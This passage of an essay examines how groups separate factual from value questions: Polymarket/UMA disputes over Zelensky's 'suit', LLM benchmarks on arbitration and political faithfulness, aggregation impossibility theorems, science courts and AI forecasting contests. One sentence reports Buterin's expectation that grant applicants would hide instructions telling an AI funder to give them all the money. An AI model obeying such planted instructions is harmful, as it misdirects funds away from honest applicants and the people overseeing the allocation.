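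Polymarket leaves such disputes to UMA, a separate blockchain system. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains the procedure. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. The answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period, from two hours to two days. People challenge only about 1.5% of proposals. When they do, holders of UMA's digital token vote on the answer. They submit their votes secretly, reveal them later and lose money if they voted for the wrong answer.

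Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three votes, weighted by the number of tokens each voter had staked:

| Dispute | No suit, or no suit yet | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| 30 June | 94.00% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | 94.55% | 5.44% |

The market closed as "No" on 8 July. Some traders complained that a few large token holders had too much power, and UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation.

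More evidence could not have settled the dispute, because everyone had seen the photographs. A tailor could have examined the cloth and confirmed that the jacket matched the trousers, but that would have mattered only to people who thought matching cloth was what made a suit. Here are four definitions that a voter could have used:

| Definition of "suit" | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| A jacket and trousers cut from the same cloth | Yes, if Protos was right about the fabric |
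| Whatever credible news outlets call a suit | Arguably yes |
| A traditional Western business suit, with a tie | No |
| Whatever UMA's voters had previously counted as a suit | No |

The last definition had some support. The Defiant's *Polymarket caught in crossfire over Zelenskyy suit bet* reports that UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. Even the second definition, which is closest to the written rule, doesn't specify which outlets are credible or how many of them make a consensus, so someone must again decide how much evidence is enough.

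Calling something a suit neither praises nor condemns it, so "suit" isn't a thick word like "cruel". Values entered through the choice of definition. Traders could object that it was unfair to change the standard if they had relied on the May ruling, or to ignore the headlines if they had relied on the written rule. People could also disagree about the purpose of the bet. Zelensky had linked wearing a suit to the end of the war, so some traders were in effect betting on peace, and a smarter black jacket was irrelevant to that bet.

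UMA voters lose money for a wrong answer, and the vote itself establishes which answer is right, so each voter has a reason to choose what they expect the others to choose. The May ruling made it easy to guess how the others would vote. The large majorities therefore don't show that nearly all the voters thought the outfit wasn't a suit.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five language models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions, with instructions to use only information from before UMA's decision. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's final answer 89.58% of the time, and the weakest model, a version of GPT-4o with web search, did so 71.43% of the time. A group could use such a model for a cheap forecast of what UMA will decide. But when a dispute is about what a word means, agreement with UMA shows only that the model interpreted the word as the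 token holders did, not that this interpretation is right.

In the same study, Wen and colleagues tested whether models could predict from a market's rules whether someone would dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. They conclude that disputes come mainly from events, such as conflicting reports or late confirmation, and that unclear rules play a smaller part. But the models may also have done poorly because unclear wording is hard to spot in advance, and this explanation fits the suit case better. "Suit" looked like a clear word until Zelensky wore something on the borderline, so a reader of the rules had little reason to expect trouble. Optimism's traders were similarly surprised when its definition of deposits left Rocket Pool with a score of zero.

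### Which facts make it into the answer?

An answer can contain only true statements and still favour one side through what it leaves out. A one-page summary of the flood barrier might give the number of homes it would protect and omit the number that would lose their view. Nobody can include everything, and what is relevant depends on what matters to the people asking. Carrier (2021) argues in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* that social values are essential for establishing which questions are significant and which evidence is relevant to them.

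Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested how well language models pass on political information. They used material from official voting guides for the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands, in which parties give their position on policy statements and explain it. The researchers made 485 short passages from these explanations, covering 15 parties. They gave each passage to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash and asked for the party's position. Three smaller models then judged the answers by majority vote, using 13 yes-or-no questions that fall under three measures:

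- *Faithfulness* is whether the answer matches the evidence, without inventing claims or merging opposite positions.
- *Impartiality* is whether the answer avoids praising or criticising the party, adding loaded language, softening the party's rhetoric or presenting its opinions as facts.
- *Epistemic calibration* is whether the answer is as confident as the evidence allows and admits what the evidence doesn't show.

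The researchers also altered the evidence in five ways. These are the average scores for Germany:

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| A clear passage | 97% |
| The clear passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of 97% |
| An opposing party's position, presented as this party's own | Within 1 point of 97% |
| No passage | 86% |
| A passage too vague to show the party's position | 85% |
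| Two passages that contradict each other | 80% |

Across all conditions, Claude scored 91.8%, GPT 91.3% and Qwen 86.6%. The models did best on impartiality (98%) and worst on calibration (85%). So they rarely took sides openly, and most of their failures came from treating poor evidence as good. When the passage was vague, the models pointed this out in only 61% of answers, and in about a quarter they added claims that weren't in the passage. When two German passages conflicted, GPT and Qwen often reported the first and ignored the second. The Dutch results were higher, with the models in the same order.

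In the third row of the table, the benchmark counts an answer as faithful if it matches the passage, even when the researchers have replaced the party's position with a rival's. The models therefore scored well by passing on false information about the party. That is reasonable for a tool meant to report its sources, but it means that whoever chooses the documents also largely determines the answer. The experiment doesn't test that choice, because the researchers supplied the passages themselves.

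The models also softened the party's rhetoric in between 9% and 17% of answers, depending on the judge. GPT did this most in Germany, and the far-right AfD's rhetoric was softened more than the centre-left SPD's. An answer that reports a party's opposition to a policy but omits its outrage is accurate but incomplete. Some voters will prefer it, while others will want to know how strongly the party feels. This finding is less certain than the others. The judges disagreed about softening more than about any other aspect of impartiality, and no humans checked their verdicts. The rewriting that produced the passages had also more than doubled the proportion of intensifying words such as "massive" and "radical", so some of the softening may have restored the original tone. However, passages that had grown more in rewriting were not noticeably more likely to be softened.

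The scoring itself contains value judgments. When there was no passage, GPT always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen usually said that the evidence was missing, but sometimes answered from memory and lost points for it. Of these answers, 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. Under the threshold formula, a voter who thinks a wrong answer is nine times as bad as no answer has a threshold of 90%, and so should want Claude's answers but not Qwen's. A voter who thinks the two are equally bad should want both. The benchmark's rule of penalising every such answer is therefore a judgment about which mistake is worse, though a sensible one for elections, where parties may have changed their positions since the model's training.

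### What a tool can disclose

Rudner thought scientists become more objective by "becoming precise about what value judgments are being and might have been made". An AI tool can do this by stating its threshold, its definitions and the relevant facts it left out, and by checking whether a different choice would have changed its answer.

Suppose the village asks a tool, "Will the high street flood this winter?" The tool estimates a 60% chance, answers "yes", and adds this table. The numbers are invented for this example.

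| Choice | What the tool used | Alternative | New estimate | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Say "yes" above 50% | Say "yes" above 90% | 60% | No |
| Definition of "flood" | Water on the road | Water inside a building | 52% | Yes |
| Evidence | All records since 1990 | Only records since the new pumps | 54% | Yes |

A resident can see that the threshold matters most. But changing one choice at a time can miss combinations that reverse the answer. For example, counting only water inside a building and using only recent records could together lower the estimate to 46%, which would change the answer to "no" even at the original threshold. A tool should test combinations of the few choices that matter most and report any that reverse its answer.

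Omitted facts are the hardest to disclose, because a list of everything left out would be endless. A tool can at least list the documents it found but didn't use, and name any omitted fact that would have changed the answer. When advisers make recommendations, Carrier suggests that they state values as separate premises without endorsing them, and prepare several policy packages that serve different social goals. The village might receive one plan that prioritizes keeping homes dry and another that prioritizes the river view.

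Disclosure makes an answer harder to read because it adds ranges and conditions. Many people will look only at the headline, so the default settings still have the most influence. Developers also can't disclose choices they don't know they have made, and training shapes a language model in many ways that nobody recorded.

Changing the question can expose some of these unrecorded choices. When Peters and colleagues replaced the parties' names with labels such as "Party A", the softening of the AfD's rhetoric decreased more than any other party's. The passages were otherwise the same, so the name itself had been affecting the answers. A council could run the same test on a tool that assesses building contractors by swapping the companies' names and checking whether the assessment changes.

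## Can separately settled facts and values be combined into a consistent decision?

A group can combine separately settled facts and values into a consistent decision, but only if it is sometimes willing to overrule what most, or even all, of its members want. The problem is mathematical and arises even when every member is honest, reasons well and correctly sorts every claim as fact or value.

### Majorities for both reasons and against the conclusion

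Suppose a three-member council must decide whether to lower a speed limit. The members agree that they should lower it if and only if a lower limit would save lives and the lives saved would justify the delay to drivers. The first condition is a factual claim and the second is a value claim.

| Member | Would it save lives? | Would that justify the delay? | Lower the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Yes | Yes | Yes |
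| Jonas | Yes | No | No |
| Kate | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Kate doubts that a lower limit would save anyone, but she thinks saving someone would be worth the delay. Each member's answers are consistent, yet the council accepts both reasons and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It happens here because a different majority supports each reason, and only Iris belongs to both majorities.

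Legal scholars were the first to notice that majority votes on separate questions can conflict with the majority's view of the outcome. A majority of judges may find that a contract was valid, and another majority may find that the defendant's behaviour would breach it, while most of the judges think the defendant isn't liable.

### List and Pettit's theorem

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule of a very broad kind will do. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. Each member takes a side on every claim, never accepts a claim together with its denial, and accepts whatever follows from the claims they have accepted. No rule can guarantee that the group's judgments will have these same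 three qualities if it also meets three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of such judgments that the members might hold.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and depends on it in the same way for every claim.

The council example shows why. Two members accept the factual claim, two accept the value claim, and two accept a third claim, that the first two are not both true. Under anonymity and systematicity, claims with equal support get equal treatment, so the council must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting the third means accepting that the factual and value claims are both true, although the council has rejected each of them. Larger groups with an odd number of members have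 the same problem if the extra members come in pairs, where one accepts both the factual and value claims and the other rejects both. In groups with an even number of members, a tie is enough to produce a contradiction.

A group can avoid contradictions by letting a chairperson decide, which breaks anonymity, or by requiring a larger majority. List and Pettit show that when a group votes on *k* claims, the accepted claims never contradict each other if each needs more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. The council votes on three claims, so each would need more than two thirds of the votes, which means all three members. No claim has that much support, so the council would decide nothing.

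Discussion may help too. Majority voting is consistent in an odd-numbered group if the members can be lined up so that, on every claim, everyone who says yes is at one end. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. The council can't be lined up this way, because Iris would have to stand between the other two on the reasons but at one end on the conclusion.

### Voting on the reasons or on the outcome

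A tool that separates facts from values gives up systematicity, because members vote only on the reasons and the tool works out the conclusion from those votes. The council then lowers the limit, whereas it would keep the limit if members voted only on the outcome.

Voting on reasons gives the council an explanation that it can publish and apply to the next case. A council that votes only on outcomes can contradict itself over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide.

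But voting on reasons also rewards dishonesty. Jonas believes a lower limit would save lives, but he opposes it because of the delay. If he votes "no" on the factual question, the claim loses two to one and he gets the outcome he wants. The official record would then contain a finding that most of the council disbelieves.

Voting separately on each reason can even produce a decision that every voter opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if and only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these reasons, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each reason is accepted by two of the three workers, so voting on the reasons would commit them to giving up the pay rise.

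In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) examined how far better rules can prevent this. The workers could require more than two thirds support for each reason. If all three reasons passed, fewer than a third of the workers would have rejected each one, so at least one worker must have accepted all three. This solution doesn't extend to more complicated decisions, such as when a council approves a project if it meets at least three of five criteria. Nehring proved that any rule for settling those criteria one by one will overrule a unanimous council in some cases, unless the rule makes one member a dictator.

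### Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem

Yes-or-no votes don't record how sure people are or how much they care. A group could record both by asking each member for probabilities and values. In separate aggregation, the group combines the probabilities into one set and the values into one ranking, then uses the two results to decide. Futarchy is one form of separate aggregation.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that this has a limit as well. In their model, the members and the group all prefer whichever option has the highest expected value. The procedure for combining the members' views must meet these conditions:

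- It works whatever the members believe and want.
- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- If all the members give the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- If all the members prefer one option to another, the group doesn't choose the other. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

The only procedures that meet all five take the group's probabilities from a single member and ignore what everyone else believes.

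A small case shows where the conflict comes from. A and B are considering a plan whose results depend on an uncertain event, and they have opposite stakes and opposite beliefs.

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Probability of the event | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −2 | 90% | +0.7 |
| B | −2 | +1 | 10% | +0.7 |
| Group (values added, beliefs averaged) | −1 | −1 | 50% | −1 |

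Both approve of the plan, but one will gain 1 and the other will lose 2, so the pair loses 1 whatever happens.

The next table gives the expected result for each person's values under each person's beliefs.

| | With A's belief (90%) | With B's belief (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| A's values | +0.7 | −1.7 |
| B's values | −1.7 | +0.7 |

When A and B vote on the plan, only the two positive numbers matter, because each person combines their own values with their own beliefs. Separate aggregation drops the link between a person's beliefs and values, so all four numbers count, and their average is −0.5 per person. *Bayesian group agents and two modes of aggregation* (2003) calls the first approach *ex ante* aggregation, which combines the members' own expected values directly (+1.4 for the pair), and the second *ex post* aggregation, which combines probabilities and values separately (−1).

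A gains on average only if the event is more than two thirds likely, and B only if it is less than one third likely. At any pooled probability in between, both lose on average, so the plan looks bad however the group weighs A's interests against B's.

Larger possible losses rule out more pooled probabilities. If each member stood to gain 1 or lose 8, both would still approve, because each would expect to gain 0.1. But at any pooled probability between about 11% and 89%, both would have an expected loss. As the possible loss approaches 9, the excluded range grows to cover everything between 10% and 90%. A pooled probability above 90% or below 10% fails too, because the group would then accept some bets that both members would refuse. That leaves only 90%, which is A's belief, and 10%, which is B's. Under Hylland and Zeckhauser's full theorem, the group must also adopt the same member's beliefs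 every time.

In *Agents in Discord*, Metschl summarises a later, more restrictive version of the theorem, in which the group must also take its values from a single member if the members' probabilities differ enough. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar impossibility for a wider class of preferences, so letting the group decide by something more flexible than expected value doesn't solve the problem either.

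### Spurious unanimity

Most of the conditions look reasonable, so a group has to decide which to drop. The French philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin argued against the Pareto principle. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015), written in 1997, he calls it "spurious unanimity" when people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons.

Mongin imagines a poor, traditional country that could have a free bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbour. Some people want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and people to end it. The rest want to keep the old way of life and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. Everyone therefore wants the bridge. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an outside funder no reason to build it, because a preference carries weight only through the reasons behind it, and these reasons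 conflict. He concludes only that unanimous support doesn't settle the question, not that the funder should refuse.

Mongin (2008) made a similar diagnosis of votes on reasons. He proved that replacing systematicity with a weaker condition still leads to a dictatorship, so he blamed the requirement that groups follow unanimous judgments.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, proposed a narrower rule, under which unanimity binds the group only when the members agree on the probability of every outcome of the options they are comparing. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. Their example is two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, so each must be more than 83% sure of winning. They can't both be right, and because they disagree on the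 probabilities, the rule doesn't treat their agreement to fight as binding.

Gilboa and colleagues proved that a group meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted combination of the members' probabilities and its values are a weighted combination of the members' values. Surprisingly, a condition that applies only where beliefs agree determines how the group combines beliefs that differ. So a group can combine beliefs and values separately without a dictator. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it allows every member but one to have a weight of zero, so a group that wants to give everyone a say has to add that requirement.

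Metschl objects that this rule is drastic because it ignores unanimity whenever beliefs differ in a way that affects the options. Two investors who think a shared project is 60% and 80% likely to succeed disagree on the probabilities, but their agreement to go ahead is hardly spurious. Gentler rules would count it. Under the rule in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu 2017), unanimity counts if some common belief could support everyone's preference. A belief of 70% might do this for the investors, but no common belief could do it for A and B, because A needs a probability above two thirds and B needs one below a third. Metschl also describes a proposal by the philosopher Isaac Levi, which counts a preference only if each person would keep it under everyone else's beliefs. For A and B, this requires all four numbers in the table of their values to be positive.

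Mongin thinks that restricting the Pareto principle to shared beliefs doesn't go far enough. In another version of his example, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. One camp wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but each accepts the effect it dislikes to get the one it wants. Mongin calls this agreement spurious too. That seems too strict to me, because both camps know what they are getting and prefer it to no bridge, and many political compromises work this way. A and B, by contrast, don't both know what they are getting, since at least one of them has badly misjudged the odds.

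### Is it a mistake to overrule A and B?

Nehring's answer depends on whose interests are at stake. He contrasts two investors who risk their own money with trustees who manage a fund for a child. The investors share a *self-interest* in the decision, so a group procedure needs a strong justification to overrule them both. The trustees share a *responsibility*, and their preferences matter only as evidence about what would be good for the child. Reaching a different conclusion from the same evidence therefore doesn't wrong them.

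Nehring gives two defences of self-interested people who agree. The pluralist defence is that reasonable people can have the same information and still disagree about the odds, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either has made a mistake. The liberal defence is that people have a right to make mistakes with what is theirs. He also points out that if A and B still disagree after hearing each other's views, they will both reject the pooled figure of 50%, so telling them to act on it means telling them to use a number that neither believes.

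These are good reasons to leave A and B alone if they are making a private bet, but much weaker ones if they are councillors and the plan moves public money between their districts. One district will then lose twice as much as the other gains, whoever is right, and each councillor approves only because they expect the other's residents to lose. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, mentions a grimmer case, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Splitting facts from values is useful here because a simple vote would have hidden the conflict.

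Even so, calling A and B's plan a loss depends partly on a value judgment. The group has to accept a way of comparing gains and losses between people in which a loss of 2 to one person outweighs a gain of 1 to another.

### When pooling the facts causes the trouble

Sometimes a procedure overrules a unanimous group for no good reason. Nehring describes two people who would share the profits of an investment equally. The investment pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance of both happening is above 10%.

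| | First thing happens | Second thing happens | Both happen | Invest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor 1 | 90% | 10% | 9% | No |
| Investor 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% | No |
| Average of each column, then multiplied | 50% | 50% | 25% | Yes |

The investors want the same thing and agree that the chance of success is 9%. The recommendation to invest comes entirely from splitting the factual question into two parts and averaging each part separately. Other ways of averaging avoid the error in this example. But Nehring constructs a case with six uncertain events in which every method that treats people equally and pools each event separately will sometimes contradict a unanimous group. A tool can guard against this by also asking people for the probability of the final outcome, and investigating any large difference between their answers and the figure calculated from the parts.

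Members may also hold different evidence. Mongin imagines an urn in which 1% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them (none or two). Someone who drew a white ball will answer 1%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew a white one. If both answer 1%, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the right answer is 100%. Averaging their answers would still give 1%. If the two had compared notes first, they would have reached the right answer themselves. This is a reason for tools to collect people's evidence before pooling their estimates.

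Another difficulty is that the group's belief can depend on whether it averages before or after updating on new evidence, which it shouldn't. Suppose A and B think an event is 90% and 10% likely, then learn something that is twice as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. If the group averages their beliefs first and then updates the 50%, it gets 67%. If A and B update first, they reach about 95% and 18%, which average 56%.

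*Geometric* pooling solves this problem. It multiplies the members' probabilities for each possible outcome, takes the root (the square root for two people), and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A and B then get 67% in either order. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that a group that is rational both at any one time and as it learns must combine values by weighted sums and beliefs geometrically, given continuity and a minimal form of unanimity. However, geometric pooling can contradict a probability everyone agrees on. Nehring notes that it gives the investment in his example a 25% chance of success, though both investors put it at 9%.

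### What a tool can promise

A tool that reports facts and values separately, and gives more than one person a say in each, can't guarantee that it will always recommend an option that all its users prefer, but it can guarantee this when they also agree about the facts. It should tell users about this limit before they vote. In yes-or-no decisions, it should also announce beforehand whether the vote on the reasons or the vote on the outcome will count, because anyone who chooses between them afterwards can choose the result.

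The conflict between unanimity and separate aggregation can't arise in some situations. If the tool averages probabilities for whole outcomes and adds up values, the group's verdict is an average of all the combinations of one person's values with one person's beliefs. It follows that the tool will never overrule a unanimous group in these cases:

- Everyone has the same beliefs, so each row of the table repeats one number.
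- Everyone has the same values, so each column does.
- Everyone would still prefer the option under anybody else's beliefs, as Levi's rule requires.

The Denver method can produce the first case if the policymakers accept the experts' ratings as their own beliefs. If they privately doubt the ratings, the group may still end up with a bullet that none of them wanted.

To check for these cases, a tool needs information about its users' beliefs and values, which it can't reliably infer from their choices. Suppose a resident would pay twice as much for an insurance policy that pays out in a wet year as for one that pays the same amount in a dry year. She may think a wet year is twice as likely, or she may need the money twice as much when her cellar is flooded. Mongin showed in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that the impossibility disappears if the value of an outcome can depend without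 limit on the circumstances in which it happens. But then a person's choices no longer reveal their probabilities, so they can't be used to separate beliefs from values. A tool has to ask people about each directly and rely on them to answer honestly.

When the tool finds a conflict, it can report it instead of quietly overruling anyone. It could tell A and B that they both support the plan, that A is relying on the event happening and B on it not happening, and that together they will lose 1 either way. They might then look for better evidence about the event. If they agreed that its probability was 50%, both would drop the plan. If they agreed on 95%, A would still want the plan and B would not, and they would openly disagree about who should bear the loss.

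## Who should settle each kind of question, and what should AI do?

People should decide what a group wants, while experts and AI systems estimate what each option would do. This works only if outsiders can challenge both the estimates and the decision to treat a question as factual. The methods for combining beliefs and values take both as given, and theorists disagree about who should supply them.

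### Four ways to divide the work

Thomas Christiano, an American political philosopher, wants citizens to choose society's aims and experts to work out how to achieve them. According to Ivanković's *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (2015), Christiano thinks citizens stay "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose the basic aims, including the trade-offs between values. Law and economics are too complicated for people with full-time jobs, but people can come to understand their own values well. In the village with the flood problem, residents would decide how much the river view is worth compared with dry cellars, and engineers would work out whether a barrier or better pumps would serve those priorities.

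Experts could quietly pursue their own aims. To guard against this, Christiano relies on a chain of people who each understand part of what the next one knows. For example, an economist explains a policy to an analyst, who explains it to a politician or a journalist, who explains it to everyone else. Citizens can then judge, at least roughly, whether the policy serves the aims they chose. Christiano also wants experts with different social perspectives to compete, so that no one group dominates.

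Citizens have less control in this scheme than the driving metaphor implies. They mostly choose between packages of aims that parties and civil society groups assemble, and experts may screen out aims that conflict with scientific findings. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, lists three common objections to giving experts authority: nobody is an expert on what is politically or morally right, experts have interests of their own, and institutions can corrupt even good experts' decisions. Christiano largely avoids the first objection by leaving values to citizens, but the other two still apply to his experts on means.

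Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, gives ordinary people a larger part in settling the facts. She is an epistemic democrat, which means she values democracy partly because it tends to find good answers. One of her arguments in *Democratic Reason* (2013) uses a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 people, that rises to about 99.9%.

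She also argues that people who think differently get stuck at different points in a problem. Engineers who trained together might all overlook a blocked drain that a resident knows about because their cellar is the first to flood.

Both arguments depend on strong assumptions. If each person has only a 45% chance of being right, a majority of the 101 will be right about 16% of the time, and adding more people lowers that chance further. The calculation also assumes that people judge independently, which they don't if they have all heard the same rumour. For the argument about diversity, Landemore relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which assumes that everyone ranks the possible solutions the same way. It therefore supports letting citizens help with the facts once a group has agreed on its goal, but doesn't show that diversity will settle a disagreement about the goal.

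The German sociologist Ortwin Renn divides the work among three groups. Renn, Webler and colleagues described the procedure in *Public Participation in Decision Making* (1993):

1. Organisations with a stake in the decision say what matters to them, and researchers turn their answers into a shared list of criteria.
2. Experts estimate how each option would perform on each criterion. They have to explain their disagreements to one another, and the range stays in the record if they can't resolve them.
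3. Randomly chosen citizens study the estimates, weigh the criteria and recommend an option.

Renn's procedure is close to the Denver method, except that citizens set the weights. It also makes good use of organised groups, since an anglers' club will think of harms to the river that a random sample of residents might miss. But the list of criteria may omit the concerns of people who have no organisation, so citizens should be able to add criteria and ask the experts for further work.

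In a 2025 essay, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed dividing the work between AI and people when a group faces too many decisions to discuss them all. He described AI as the engine and people as the steering wheel. A human jury carefully judges a small sample of cases, anyone can submit an AI model that judges every case, and the models that best match the jury decide the rest. *Distilled human judgment reifying AI alignment*, a post by an Ethereum Foundation employee, compares this to a teacher who can grade only 100 of 1,000 assignments.

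The foundation set up two competitions to try the method. One divides funding between open-source software projects, and the other identifies digital wallets that belong to bots. Whether a bot controls a wallet is a factual question that more evidence could settle, and the jury could get it wrong. How much a project deserves depends partly on what the jury values, so a model that matches the jury on funding has copied its priorities along with any factual mistakes. The sample also shows only roughly how often a model will disagree with people, not in which cases. If a model agrees with the teacher on 90 of the 100 graded assignments, it will probably disagree on about 90 of the other 900.

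Buterin doesn't want a single AI system to hand out the money. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*, he expects applicants to hide instructions in their proposals telling the AI to give them all the funds. He proposes an open competition between models instead, where anyone can call for a human jury to check a result.

### The science court

In 1967, Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, proposed an institution that would settle disputed facts before politicians chose a policy. It became known as the science court, and in 1976 a presidential advisory task force that he led published a plan for testing it. Each side would appoint scientists as advocates, who would list the factual claims their case depended on, and the other side would accept or contest each one. The advocates would then cross-examine each other on the contested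 claims in front of scientist-judges from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the outcome. The judges would publish the claims both sides accepted and their own findings on the rest, but would not recommend a policy.

The plan had some good features. It separated the roles of advocate and judge, which scientists who advise governments often combine. It would also have shown how much the two sides already agreed on.

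The court never became a working institution. The best-known attempt to use it was in Minnesota in the late 1970s, when Governor Rudy Perpich offered a science court on the health and safety of a high-voltage power line that farmers were protesting against. But the farmers also disputed whether anyone needed the line and whether power companies should be able to take farmland for it. A court confined to health and safety couldn't settle those questions, and a finding that the line was safe would have looked like a verdict in favour of building it. The two sides never agreed on terms for the court, and the companies finished the line.

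Critics also doubted that judges could keep values out of their findings. To rule that a line is "safe" when evidence is thin, judges must decide how much proof is enough, as Douglas argued about dioxin research. A courtroom contest may also push scientists to defend a side instead of admitting uncertainty. Kantrowitz's defenders could reply that politicians use the same uncertain science anyway, with less scrutiny. That is a good reason to hold public cross-examinations, but not to let the judges make the final decision.

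### Two reports on risk

In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. It distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how much harm something causes, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. An assessment has four parts:

- finding out whether a substance can cause a harm
- estimating how the harm varies with the dose
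- estimating how much of it people are exposed to
- combining these results into a description of the risk

The committee advised against putting scientists and policymakers in separate institutions, partly because the two groups need to talk to each other, though people often remember the report as arguing for that separation. It wanted agencies to keep the distinction between science and policy clear in their written work. It also recognised that assessors face many choices that science alone can't settle, such as whether to count benign tumours, and recommended that agencies write guidelines for these choices in advance. Guidelines make the choices consistent and visible, though officials still have to make value judgments when they write them.

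The council revised its approach in *Understanding Risk* (1996) because a scientifically sound assessment could still answer the wrong question. Engineers in the village might calculate the average yearly damage from floods and then learn that residents were mainly worried about evacuating the nursing home at night. The report recommended involving the people affected from the start, when analysts decide what to study, and then alternating between analysis and discussion. It kept the distinction between analysis and value judgment but dropped the assumption that analysts should finish before anyone else begins.

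A tool should let residents see early estimates, say what is missing and ask for more. If it collected every factual answer before asking about values, it would repeat the mistake that the 1996 report tried to correct.

### Should AI have the last word on facts?

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared teams of AI bots with teams of professional human forecasters since 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

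| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Bots and professionals were statistically tied in summer 2026 (p = 0.935), which means two equally good teams would show a gap at least as large as theirs about 94% of the time. Metaculus warned after the spring contest that a result like this doesn't prove the teams are equal. The spring data were compatible with a professional lead of almost 5 points or a bot lead of more than 2. Individual professionals also took the top four places in the summer. But other evidence also suggests that AI now matches the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs another forecasting benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity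 with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

The contests are also relevant to Landemore's claim about large groups. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored about −2. In the summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A few good bots did better together than the best one did alone, but adding weak ones made the team worse. Bots often run on the same few models, so these results are weak evidence about groups of people, who may make more varied mistakes.

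The contests give a council reasonable grounds to think that an AI forecast is now about as good as one from an expensive team of professionals, but they use questions that can be scored soon afterwards. Typical questions in the spring asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell its shares by mid-March. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, points out that such short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude.

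Many of the questions that matter for policy are different:

- *Effects of a policy.* Nobody can fully check a forecast of how many floods the barrier would prevent, a problem that futarchy shares.
- *Distant outcomes.* If the barrier should last fifty years, nobody can score the forecast in time to learn from it.
- *Vague terms.* The organisers give forecasters the exact conditions for a "yes" and the fine print. A council would have to write its own definition of "flood" before any forecaster could start.

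A village could test an AI system on related questions whose answers will be known soon, such as how many hours the high street will be under water this winter. A good record would justify giving more weight to the system's longer-term forecasts, but it would be indirect evidence, and weaker for forecasts further into the future.

Even an accurate AI system shouldn't automatically become the adjudicator. Its answer depends on the documents it receives, and people who want a particular answer have a reason to tamper with those documents. Moore argues in *Critical Elitism* that experts' authority ultimately depends on public judgment, where people can still protest against, oppose and scrutinise the experts. An AI system whose findings nobody could overturn would lack that authority, however accurate it had been.

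Experts are open to pressure too, and someone has to end an argument about facts. For routine questions, such as whether the river gauge passed three metres last night, an AI system could give an answer that stands unless someone objects. For questions that could change the group's decision, it should supply an estimate and its evidence, and people should settle the answer. Community Notes already works roughly this way, since AI systems write many of the notes but human raters decide which ones X displays.

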